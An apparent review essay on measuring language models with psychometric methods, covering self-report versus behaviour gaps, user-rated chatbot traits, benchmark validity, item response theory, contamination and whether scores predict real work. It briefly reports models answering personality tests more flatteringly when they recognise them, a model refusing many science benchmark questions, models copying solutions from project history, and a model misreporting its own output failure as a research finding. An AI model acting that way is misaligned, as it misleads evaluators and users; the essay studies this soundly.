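### Why answers and behaviour differ

Questionnaires may predict behaviour poorly because they are too broad. Within one conversation, items about specific actions did far better than the Big Five. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that they built part of this advantage into the comparison, since their items named the policy against which they scored the behaviour, but they argue that such items are meant to be specific. Specific items also failed to predict sycophancy in a new conversation, however, so breadth can't be the only problem. Rewriting the items for models doesn't seem to solve it either, since a questionnaire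 designed for models and tested on 25 of them also left a gap between answers and behaviour.

An auditor also has to know which behaviour matters before writing specific items, and may then find it simpler to test the behaviour. The entire main experiment, with about 103,000 requests to 11 models, cost around $200. Questionnaires would save more money where the behaviour is expensive to test, such as when an agent works on a project for days, but none of these studies covers such a case.

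A change of context explains the sycophancy results well, because the models' intentions stayed fairly stable while their behaviour depended on whether a questionnaire came first. This explanation doesn't fit the implicit bias results, where the behaviour hardly changed between conversations (0.98) and still contradicted what the models had endorsed.

That contradiction fits the idea that training shapes how a model describes itself separately from how it acts. Developers train chatbots to reject prejudice, and a blunt item such as "Women are too easily offended" gives a model an obvious cue to do so, while a request for a reference letter does not. Jung and colleagues suggest this as a cause of their results. Salecha and colleagues found that models gave more flattering answers when they could recognise a personality test, which also fits the idea. The contrast between endorsing fairness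 and sorting words in a biased way was also strongest in the two Claude models (−0.97 and −0.95) and almost absent in Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Maverick. Kocielnik and colleagues read this as a possible sign of safety training, though they didn't compare models with more and less of it.

Han and colleagues come closest to such a comparison. They gave the questionnaires to six base models and to the instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The tuned versions described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic, and their answers were generally more stable. This shows that training changes self-description, but they gave the behavioural tasks only to tuned models, so we can't tell whether training changed behaviour less than self-description or in a different direction. Running the same tasks on both versions of each model would directly test this explanation.

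## Tests designed for language models

If questionnaires fail on language models because they ask about human traits, the obvious remedy is to write new ones, as Sühr and colleagues and others have urged. Rewording Big Five items to suit a chatbot doesn't seem to be enough. *The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison by Zierahn and colleagues in which two reworded questionnaires had items well suited to chatbots, but the answers still didn't form the five expected factors.

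A more thorough approach starts from what models do and derives the traits from the data. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (June 2026), by the independent researcher Juan Manuel Contreras, takes this approach and then compares the scores with people's ratings of how the models behaved.

### Building the test

The first step is to list behaviours on which models differ. Kriegmair and Wulff found stable differences between models, at least in how they rate particular words. Contreras used earlier research on chatbots to list 12 tendencies, including agreeing with users, refusing harmless requests, hedging, apologising and adding detail nobody asked for. The list was only a guide for writing items, and the final factors did not have to match it.

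For each tendency, Contreras wrote 20 statements to be rated from 1 to 5 and five short scenarios with four possible replies, for a total of 300 items. The statements describe behaviour rather than feelings. They avoid self-criticism and the words "always" and "never", because models tend to give uniform answers to self-critical or absolute claims. About half the statements are reverse-keyed. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* also recommends expert review and a pilot test at this stage. Contreras revised the items and got informal comments from language models.

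In March 2026, 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. They included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Contreras then ran a factor analysis of the 240 rating items on half of the runs. A standard rule, which keeps only factors stronger than those in random data, suggested 19 factors. Most were too small to interpret, so Contreras compared solutions with five to nine factors and chose five. They kept 100 items:

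- responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request)
- deference (staying within the request and withholding judgement)
- boldness (being original, confident and opinionated)
- guardedness (being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests)
- verbosity (adding disclaimers, preambles and offers of more help)

Alpha was between 0.930 and 0.974. The length of the scales doesn't explain these high values, since the ten boldness items would reach 0.93 only with a mean correlation of about 0.57.

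The other half of the runs produced almost the same factor loadings, with similarity coefficients of at least 0.957, where 1 means an identical pattern. But both halves come from the same 25 models, so this shows only that those models answer consistently. Contreras better tested whether the factors would hold for other models by repeating the analysis 17 times, leaving out one developer's models each time. All five factors stayed similar (at least 0.90) in 13 of the 17 analyses, but without OpenAI's four models, the similarity for the verbosity factor dropped to 0.61. The five-factor structure also fitted the second half of the data poorly. Its comparative fit index (CFI) was 0.53, or 0.65 when items could load on several factors, both below the minimum of 0.90 that Contreras had set in advance.

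### Comparing the scores with behaviour

The last step is to check the scores against something other than the questionnaire. Contreras gave each model 20 everyday prompts, five times each, and collected 2,500 replies. In one prompt, the user asks when the Roman Empire fell, and in another, the user plans to boil an expensive steak for 20 minutes. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on five statements, one per factor. The statement for verbosity was that the AI provided more information than the user had asked for. Three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) rated the full set on the same statements, except that none rated replies from its own developer's models.

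The table shows correlations across the 25 models. The second column corrects the first for unreliable measurement.

| Factor | Self-report and people | Corrected | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | −0.18 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.14 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
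| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and model judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, but the models' own descriptions were nearly unrelated to people's ratings (mean 0.09, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). For instance, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

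Part of the problem could be the ratings. Each model's score rests on a median of 37 ratings, and noise in either measure lowers the correlation between them. To estimate the noise, Contreras repeatedly split each model's ratings into random halves and checked how well the halves agreed across models. For verbosity, this gave a reliability of 0.31 for the human ratings. The self-report scores were almost perfectly reliable (0.994). Even if self-described verbosity matched real verbosity exactly, the highest correlation we could expect to observe would be

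√(0.31 × 0.994) = 0.56

Dividing the observed correlation of 0.40 by this maximum of 0.56 gives a corrected correlation of 0.71. The correlations for the other four factors are near zero, and dividing them by 0.6 or 0.7 leaves them near zero. Guardedness had the most reliable human ratings (0.62), so noise in those ratings is an especially poor explanation for its low correlation.

The 0.71 figure for verbosity is very uncertain. The interval for the uncorrected 0.40 runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of that size would take about 50 models. Self-described verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12), but was a somewhat better predictor of how often it offered further help (0.35).

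### What the gap rules out

When a Big Five score fails to predict a model's behaviour, either the model's self-descriptions are uninformative or human traits such as extraversion are the wrong thing to ask about. Contreras asked about things chatbots do, such as refusing, adding disclaimers and giving unrequested advice, and still found almost no relation between the models' answers and their behaviour, so the use of human traits can't be the whole explanation. With both kinds of test, models could answer consistently without their scores predicting what they did. When Kocielnik and colleagues gave models personas, the average alphas for the Big Five were between 0.79 and 0.86, about the same as in people, but the scores predicted very little.

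Contreras concludes that self-description and behaviour are largely disconnected in current models. That may be right, but a flaw in the new scales could also explain this result. Some items were reverse-keyed relative to the original 12 tendencies, but the factor analysis regrouped the items into five scales. In the published scoring key, all the items within each scale count in the same direction. A model's responsiveness score, for example, is simply how strongly it disagrees with 29 statements.

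One reverse-scored item is "I treat user instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification". Another is that the model follows instructions exactly as stated, even when it thinks a different approach would work better. These items are nearly opposites, but rejecting either one raises the score. On the boldness scale, a model gains points both for agreeing that it states things plainly without qualification and for agreeing that it adds reminders that individual situations differ.

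One would expect this if the scales partly measure a preference for one end of the rating scale. Such a preference would also make the scales correlate with each other. Models that favour low numbers would score high on responsiveness and deference, where disagreeing raises the score, and low on the other three, where agreeing raises it. The three strongest correlations between the scales fit this pattern: −0.64 between deference and guardedness, −0.63 between responsiveness and boldness, and 0.43 between responsiveness and deference. But boldness, guardedness and verbosity are only weakly related to one another, so a single bias can't explain all the results. Contreras acknowledges that a tendency to agree may have inflated the alphas.

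The rating format may also have contributed in another way. The scenario items covered the same 12 tendencies as the statements but had the model choose its most likely reply, and the two formats ranked the models in almost unrelated orders (a mean correlation of −0.07). If two ways of asking a model about itself disagree this much, at least one of them is a poor measure of how the model sees its own behaviour.

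The choice of prompts matters too. A question about crocodiles and alligators gives a model little reason to be guarded. Restricting the analysis to the four prompts written to test guardedness raised the correlation with people's ratings from −0.14 to 0.35. For responsiveness, using only the prompts written to test it lowered the correlation from 0.18 to −0.42. These figures are based on very few ratings per model, and Contreras sensibly treats them as ideas for further research.

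### Model judges as a criterion

Human raters are slow, so developers often have one model rate another's output. On responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but only at 0.18 with people's ratings. A company that validated the scale against model judges alone would have concluded that it worked. Contreras suggests that training may give models a shared idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, which affects both their self-descriptions and their ratings of other models. Length, formatting and exclamation marks don't explain the correlation with model judges' ratings, since it rose to 0.67 after Contreras controlled for them.

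However, the evidence for a real difference between people and judges is weak. A simple correction for testing five factors raises the *p*-value from 0.042 to 0.21. Noise also accounts for some of the gap. People's responsiveness ratings had a reliability of 0.47, so a true correlation of 0.53 would show up as about 0.36. The judges had an advantage because they rated over eight times as many replies. Contreras also couldn't rule out that a single factor explains all three measures. An earlier version of the paper had ruled it out, but that result disappeared when Contreras corrected a scoring error.

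The finding is clearer for verbosity, where the model judges' ratings correlated at 0.87 with the number of words in a reply, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. The models seem to rate verbosity mostly by length, whereas people can find a long answer appropriate and a short one padded. Using several model judges doesn't correct this bias, because they all share it.

### Traits from records of behaviour

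A test can also use records of what a model does instead of the model's descriptions of itself. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 345,667 records of work by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps, often with software tools. They removed unsuitable records and sampled the rest, which left 27,803 from 80 models. They used another model to label the actions in each step and a word-counting program to analyse the language. This gave 318 features, such as how often one kind of action follows another.

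An agent's behaviour depends on the task and on the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated the average effect of each task and harness and subtracted it. They kept a feature only if it passed three tests:

- **Stability.** Averages from two random halves of a model's records on a task had to agree, with a reliability of at least 0.7.
- **Consistency.** Differences between models on one task had to recur on other tasks, with a mean correlation of at least 0.3.
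- **Discrimination.** At least 10 per cent of the remaining variance had to lie between models.

The 79 surviving features formed six factors. The researchers named the two factors based on actions "planful" and "deliberate", and the four based on language "talkative", "responsible", "energetic" and "absolutist". Newer models were more planful, and more planful models tended to succeed more often at their tasks.

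The second test checks whether a tendency carries over from one kind of work to another, which a questionnaire can't show. The thresholds are lenient, though. A feature can pass when 90 per cent of its variance lies within models, and a correlation of 0.3 between tasks makes a model's style in programming only a rough guide to its style in customer service. The factor names are also interpretations, since a factor like "energetic" summarises patterns of word use.

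The six factors were almost unrelated to the models' Big Five self-reports. The average absolute correlation was 0.11, and unrelated scores would give about 0.1 with this many models. Because the self-reports used human traits, this result can't distinguish between the two explanations that Contreras tried to separate. But it comes from ordinary agent tasks that weren't designed to elicit a particular trait.

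### Asking the people who use the system

Dregger and colleagues had people rate the personality of a chatbot they had just seen or used. The 395 participants, all German-speaking, took part in one of three experiments:

- 172 people got film recommendations from GPT-4o, which used different kinds of humour or none.
- 88 people watched a video of a scripted chatbot handling a parcel return with more or less willingness to help.
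- 135 people had GPT-4o mini help them spot phishing emails, in versions that sounded more or less like a machine.

The questionnaire had about 90 statements, such as "The system makes jokes about the user". It covered both human traits, such as agreeableness, and traits meant for machines, such as artificiality. It clearly detected some differences in behaviour. On average, people rated the chatbot with aggressive humour 4.00 out of 5 for that kind of humour, compared with 1.88 for GPT-4o without a personality prompt.

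In the third experiment, participants also rated the chatbot on the BFI-2-S, a 30-item Big Five questionnaire. Its alphas were between 0.25 and 0.53, and its items formed no interpretable factors. The new questionnaire's alphas were between 0.74 and 0.93, and participants were less likely to consider its items unsuitable.

The comparison somewhat favours the new questionnaire, because the researchers chose its scales and items by analysing the same 135 people's answers. Very few of its items are also reverse-keyed, whereas the BFI-2-S has equal numbers of regular and reverse-keyed items. A tendency to agree with everything therefore lowers the alphas of the BFI-2-S and raises those of the new questionnaire. The questionnaires' lengths matter less, since doubling the number of extraversion items from six to twelve would raise alpha only from 0.25 to 0.40.

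The new structure isn't settled either. Five dimensions appeared in both the first and third experiments: agreeableness, humour, service orientation, artificiality and Machiavellianism (manipulative and controlling behaviour). Conscientiousness appeared only in the first and honesty only in the third. The second experiment was too small to give a stable result. Extraversion, one of the most studied traits in chatbot design, never formed its own factor.

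These scores measure the impression a chatbot makes, which depends on the person as well as the chatbot. In the third experiment, every participant used the same model under one of four prompts, so much of the variation in the ratings was between people. For example, the prompt for the most machine-like version asked for intrusive behaviour, but Machiavellianism ratings did not detectably differ between the versions. They were higher among participants who readily attribute human qualities to machines. A high alpha here doesn't show that the questionnaire's scores can distinguish one chatbot from another.

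A company that wants customers to enjoy its chatbot is right to measure users' impressions of it. An auditor looking for manipulation needs a different measure, because a user who has been successfully deceived will disagree with the item "The system lies to the user".

### Design rules and their costs

These studies support four rules for anyone building a test for models, though none of the studies followed all of them.

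Keying should be balanced in the finished test, so that response bias isn't mistaken for a trait. Writing half the items in reverse doesn't guarantee this, as Contreras's scales show. One solution is to select the best forward-keyed items and the best reverse-keyed items separately for each factor, and drop any factor that has only one kind. This requires writing more items and will probably produce fewer factors and lower alphas, which make the test look worse even when it is better.

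Claims about behaviour should rest on samples of behaviour, which are easy to collect. Contreras needed about 258,000 requests for the questionnaires and only 2,500 for the replies, although the replies were longer. Deciding which situations to sample and how to score the results is harder. Twenty prompts cover very little of what people ask chatbots, and even hundreds of thousands of agent records provide little evidence of how a model talks to someone in distress.

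Human ratings should be the criterion when a claim is about how people will experience a model. Contreras paid raters $2.50 per session, or about $380 for all 906 ratings, and got reliabilities between 0.31 and 0.62. Raising the reliability of the verbosity ratings from 0.31 to 0.80 would take about nine times as many ratings, or roughly $3,400 before the recruitment platform's fees. A company could afford that, but it would be a real expense for an independent researcher. Model judges can rate most of the replies if people rate enough of the same ones to show where the judges go wrong. Some claims, such as whether a model gave the wrong dose of a medicine, should be checked against a reference book instead of rated by people or models.

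The fourth rule is preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses and the planned analysis before collecting data. The validity-guided workflow recommends fixing in advance what counts as one observation, when to stop collecting data and how to correct for multiple tests. Contreras preregistered, so readers can see that the planned rule gave 19 factors and that the fit missed its target. The main drawback is that researchers lose flexibility in a field where models are released and withdrawn quickly. Contreras had to drop three planned models because of access problems and use different versions of several others.

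Preregistration doesn't catch mistakes in carrying out the plan. In the earlier version of the paper, Contreras had not reverse-scored the items that needed it, and the resulting guardedness score correlated at −0.42 with the correct one. Contreras has published the items, data and scoring code, which lets other researchers find such errors but also means that later models may have the test in their training data.

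## Measuring abilities from benchmark scores

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. It is more like a school exam than a personality questionnaire because its questions usually have right answers. This removes some of the problems with self-report. A model that solves an equation shows the ability being measured, so researchers don't have to rely on its description of itself. A tendency to give socially desirable answers doesn't help it solve the equation, and a habit of choosing option B scores no better than chance if each option is correct equally often.

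People can still disagree about what a right answer shows. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, a generally valid measure of how well models solve such problems. Its developers also recommend it for studying reasoning, which is a broader claim. Solving one of the problems takes reading comprehension, arithmetic and logic, and a wrong answer doesn't show which of these was missing.

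An ability score can also depend on whether a model is willing to answer. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, refuses some scientific questions because of the company's safety policies. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports how this affected its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The testing firm Vals AI found a score of 93.18 per cent, which ranked second, when it passed the refused questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures instead, the score was 55.56 per cent, which ranked 94th. The higher score includes the older model's answers, while the lower one understates what Fable 5 knows. Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6 per cent of the questions (the gap between the two scores), so at least 89 per cent of the answers it did give were correct.

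Benchmark scores also depend on the test setup. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports experiments by the research group Epoch AI. On a set of programming tasks, switching only the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. GLM-4.6 scored around 80 per cent on GPQA Diamond through some companies' servers and below 40 per cent through others.

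### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how well benchmark developers deal with such problems. They searched 46,114 articles from six leading conferences for those that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini narrowed the 2,189 results to 522, and 29 experts read these and kept 445. For each benchmark, an expert answered a fixed list of questions about what the developers wanted to measure, which tasks they chose, how they scored the models' answers and what they claimed.

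| What the developers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with those of similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Reported uncertainty or used statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8 per cent) concerned contested concepts such as harmlessness, so only about 41 per cent of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. A contested definition is acceptable if it is explicit, because readers can then disagree with it. In Wallach and colleagues' framework, the developers who gave no definition skipped the step from a background concept to a systematised one.

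The lack of uncertainty estimates is harder to excuse, because they are easy to calculate. If a model gets 80 per cent of 200 questions right, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 74 to 86 per cent, so a two-point lead on such a benchmark is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

The percentages in the review are approximate. Two experts independently coded a sample of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

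Bean and colleagues recommend that developers define the phenomenon, measure nothing else, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse errors and justify their claims of validity. Their example of unrepresentative tasks is AIME, a mathematics competition without calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how it handles larger numbers.

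These rules are sensible, but a checklist can't remove the reasons for breaking them. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) draws on about 100 studies and traces many of the flaws to commercial competition, which rewards a record score more than a carefully measured one.

### Item response theory

A percentage score treats every question alike. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for ability tests, describes each question separately. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

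P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, which is how sharply the probability of a correct answer rises with ability. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and a test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering it correctly.

For a model with *θ* = 1 and a question with *b* = 0, the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73 if *a* = 1 and 1/(1 + exp(−2)) = 0.88 if *a* = 2. For a weaker model with *θ* = −1, the probabilities are 0.27 and 0.12. The question with higher discrimination separates the two models better, much as an item with a high factor loading gives more information about a trait.

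The amount that a question reveals about ability is its information, which in this version equals

information = *a*² · P · (1 − P)

A question's information is highest when P is 0.5 and falls to zero as P approaches 0 or 1. With *a* = 1, a question whose difficulty matches the model's ability has information 0.25. If the difficulty is four units below the model's ability, P is 0.98 and the information is 0.018, so about 14 such questions provide as much information as one well-matched question. A question that every model passes is useless for comparing those models, and researchers can't estimate its discrimination or exact difficulty because the answers don't vary.

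The theory can also reveal bad questions. Federiakin points out that on some items the chance of a correct answer falls as ability rises, and that psychometricians can find and remove these items. This could happen on a benchmark when the answer key is wrong, because strong models give the true answer and are marked wrong, while weaker models sometimes give the keyed answer by mistake.

### Saturated and contaminated benchmarks

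Benchmarks have been running out of informative questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (a test of advanced mathematics), 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 (interactive puzzles in unfamiliar environments) and 100 per cent on ExploitBench. The company describes these results as the limit of what the tests can measure, which agrees with the theory. A perfect score sets only a lower bound on a model's ability, because a higher *θ* always makes that score more likely and the formula therefore gives no finite estimate.

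Whether a benchmark is saturated can depend on the harness. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) gives ARC-AGI-3 results for two later OpenAI models, Astra and the cheaper Sol. With a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, Astra scored 100 per cent and Sol 98.2 per cent, a gap of 1.8 points. With the standard harness, they scored 70.3 and 54.9 per cent on the same puzzles, a gap of 15.4 points.

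High scores can also come from contamination. If a model has memorised a share *m* of the answers and gets the other questions right with probability P, its expected score is

*m* + (1 − *m*) · P

A model that would score 60 per cent without memorising any answers will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68 per cent if it has memorised a fifth of them. Models do significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K than on the originals, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination.

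Developers can cause a similar problem without leaking any questions if they keep whichever training methods raise the score on a popular benchmark. Their models will gradually become better at that benchmark than at the wider ability it is meant to measure. Keeping questions secret or generating new ones with a program helps against memorisation, but neither fully solves the problem of training methods selected to suit one kind of task.

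SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming on real software projects, had several of these problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then reviewed the 731 public tasks and judged 200 of them (27.4 per cent) flawed. In one, the instructions specified a single space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

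If 72.6 per cent of the tasks were sound, a model that scored 80.3 per cent must have passed more than a quarter of the flawed ones. Some of the flawed tasks had tests so shallow that incomplete solutions passed. Some models had also copied the correct solution from a project's history. The rise in scores therefore reflects both better programming and other things, and we can't tell from the total how much each contributed.

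### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Public leaderboards usually rank models by their average score over several benchmarks. Federiakin objects that a simple average assumes the questions are interchangeable. This assumption can change the ranking. In an invented example, model X scores 95 per cent on one benchmark and 50 per cent on another, and model Y scores 90 and 56 per cent. Y has the higher average, 73 against 72.5. Item response theory measures ability in log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), and on that scale the step from 90 to 95 per cent is much bigger than the step from 50 to 56. If we average the log-odds instead, X comes first with 1.47 against 1.22.

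This doesn't prove that X is the better model. The log-odds scale depends on the formula being right, and near the top of the range, a few memorised answers would produce a large but meaningless gain. But averaging percentages also requires assumptions, which most leaderboards don't state.

In the formula above, when all models answer the same questions, each correct answer counts in proportion to the question's discrimination, whatever its difficulty. This differs somewhat from Federiakin's claim that correct answers to harder questions should count for more. Difficulty does matter when models answer different questions, which often happens because developers stop running old benchmarks.

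Psychometricians put two tests on the same scale by using test-takers who took both. Suppose a model scores 88 per cent on an old benchmark and 27 per cent on a new one. In log-odds these scores are about 2 and −1, so the new benchmark is 3 units harder (if all the questions have a discrimination of 1). A later model takes only the new benchmark and scores 73 per cent, or about 1 unit. Its ability on the old benchmark's scale is 1 + 3 = 4, which corresponds to a score of about 98 per cent on the old benchmark. Researchers would use many models to estimate the gap, since one contaminated score could distort it.

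The Epoch Capabilities Index, a current use of this idea, combines many benchmarks into one scale. ProPakistani explains that this lets people compare models over long periods even when individual benchmarks saturate. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 166 in October 2026, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Epoch also uses comparisons over time to estimate how far models with downloadable weights trail closed ones. In cybersecurity, the best model with downloadable weights scored about the same as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

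A single index is a reasonable summary if one dimension accounts for most of the differences between models.

### A general factor or model size?

People's scores on nearly all mental tests correlate positively, and psychologists call the factor behind these correlations general intelligence. Researchers can analyse benchmarks the same way, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as an item. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Kearns found a dominant factor in model scores on a large public leaderboard, but concluded that it was mostly a stand-in for the number of parameters in each model.

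Differences in model size can produce such a factor. Suppose ten skills are uncorrelated among models of the same size, but each correlates at 0.8 with size. Across models of all sizes, any two of the skills will then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A factor analysis of all the models will find one general factor with a loading of 0.8 on every skill, but an analysis of models of the same size will find no general factor.

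Kearns argues that two earlier approaches to the problem both mishandled model size. Social scientists used the factor models they use for people, which don't account for size because people have no parameter count. Computer scientists adapted scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size. They compressed the benchmark scores into a few numbers and used those to predict performance on other tasks. This method assumes the scores have no measurement error, and its main number again turned out to reflect size.

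Kearns combines the two approaches in what the thesis calls a structured capabilities model. In simplified form,

capability = effect of size + everything else that affects the capability

score = loading × capability + measurement error

This version fitted the leaderboard data better than the ordinary factor model on indices that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. It was also more accurate than the scaling-law approach at predicting scores on benchmarks that Kearns had left out of the analysis. The predictions are more impressive than the fit because they could easily have failed.

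The disappearance of the dominant factor is weaker evidence, since adding model size to the equations removes whatever size explains. Size could still work by raising one general ability. If we tested children aged 6 to 16 together, age would explain much of the general factor in their scores, but we wouldn't conclude that older children are no better at reasoning. However, the factor would give us little information about how abilities differ among ten-year-olds. Similarly, a factor that follows size can be a good guide to which models are stronger overall, but provide little evidence about whether mathematics and programming draw on the same ability.

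Shared training data could also produce a general factor. Developers train on much of the same web text, and a company that pays for better mathematical data will often pay for better programming data too. The two scores will then rise together even if the skills are separate. Researchers could test this by training models of the same size on different mixtures of data. If adding mathematical data also improved programming scores, that would be evidence of a common ability.

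The strength of the general factor also depends on which models are sampled, and nobody has defined the population that the sample should represent. A leaderboard that mixes tiny models with huge ones will produce a strong general factor, while a comparison of the newest models from three companies may produce hardly any. Companies rarely publish the sizes of their newest models, so Kearns's correction is hard to apply to the models whose abilities people most want to compare.

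### Do benchmark scores predict work?

Employers care about benchmarks mainly as a guide to what a model can do for them, which is a question of criterion validity. Epoch has compared its index with models' performance on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the results against the requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet, so 100 per cent means Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks, and the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent.

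Few benchmarks would catch failures like these. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks diverge from real work because they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train models to score well on them.

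In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, including the two in the title. None met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra matches Claude Fable on the index, so the index would not help an employer choose between them.

The index may still have criterion validity, since models with higher scores on it may do better work even if none does it well enough. But even a good index can be a poor guide to small differences. Suppose the index correlates at 0.9 with scores on Epoch's tasks across a wide range of models, and the task scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The part of the task scores that the index doesn't predict then has a standard deviation of about 8.7 points, and the difference in task scores between two models with the same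 index score has a standard deviation of about 12.3. Two such models would differ by at least 10 points on the tasks about four times in ten. The index could therefore be very good at distinguishing this year's models from those of two years ago but poor at ranking the leaders. Psychologists call this restriction of range. University entrance tests, for example, predict grades less well among students who all had high scores.

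The choice of tasks also matters. GPT-6.2 Astra scores higher than Fable 5.2 on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks in 11 fields. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks Astra first overall but finds it weak at software engineering. Astra's largest gain was in the alignment tasks, where Mowshowitz quotes scores of 37.6 per cent for Astra and 9.3 per cent for Fable 5.2. If the 11 fields count equally, alignment adds about 2.6 points to Astra's overall lead.

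OpenAI also reports that Astra leads by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* notes that Astra's score covers 122 tasks and Fable 5.2's covers 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model. If those nine were unusually hard or easy, the raw scores aren't comparable.

"Real work" therefore needs a definition as much as "reasoning" does. Epoch's tasks are good evidence of how well models do research and design at Epoch, but a law firm would have to test them on its own documents. Even Epoch's average needs care as a measure of progress. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. This makes sense for comparing the best models, since a task they all pass doesn't help distinguish them. But it makes the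 average a worse estimate of how much of Epoch's work a model can do, because the average leaves out the tasks that models already do reliably.

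## Whether the measured trait exists inside the model

Even for tests of people, psychologists disagree about whether the attribute being measured has to exist for a test to be valid, and anyone who borrows their methods inherits the disagreement. Language models add a new consideration because researchers can read and change a model's internal states.

### Validity as a causal claim

Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct by its relations to other constructs and to observations. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed a simpler account, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid by this definition because temperature exists and changes in it make the mercury expand or contract.

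On this view, correlation isn't enough to make a test valid. Among schoolchildren of all ages, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. Teaching a child to read doesn't make their feet grow, so shoe size isn't a reading test. The definition also makes validity a property of the test itself, whereas under the American testing standards only interpretations of scores can be valid.

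Sühr and colleagues use this definition to argue against using human tests on models. An extraversion questionnaire doesn't meet it if models have no extraversion, or if they have it but it doesn't affect their answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* also presents the definition as a requirement for interpreting a model's scores. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, by the same author, applies it less strictly, requiring experiments on a model's internals only for claims that the model works like human cognition. That seems reasonable if a "trait" is just a pattern in behaviour, but too lenient if the trait is supposed to explain the behaviour.

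In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) thinks the causal definition is too strict. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning, as opposed to behaving as if it reasoned. Research on models' internals has mostly explained narrow things, such as how a model adds numbers. Freiesleben would keep Cronbach and Meehl's approach, which doesn't require the construct to exist. That approach may work better for models than for people, since a researcher can easily give one model many more tasks than one person. On this view, talk of capabilities is justified if it helps people describe, predict and evaluate what models do.

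This is a good answer for a company choosing software. But a prediction without a known cause can fail without warning when conditions change, just as shoe size stops predicting reading ability among children of the same age. Usefulness is also a weak defence of personality questionnaires, because they have mostly failed to predict models' behaviour.

### Quantities and ratings

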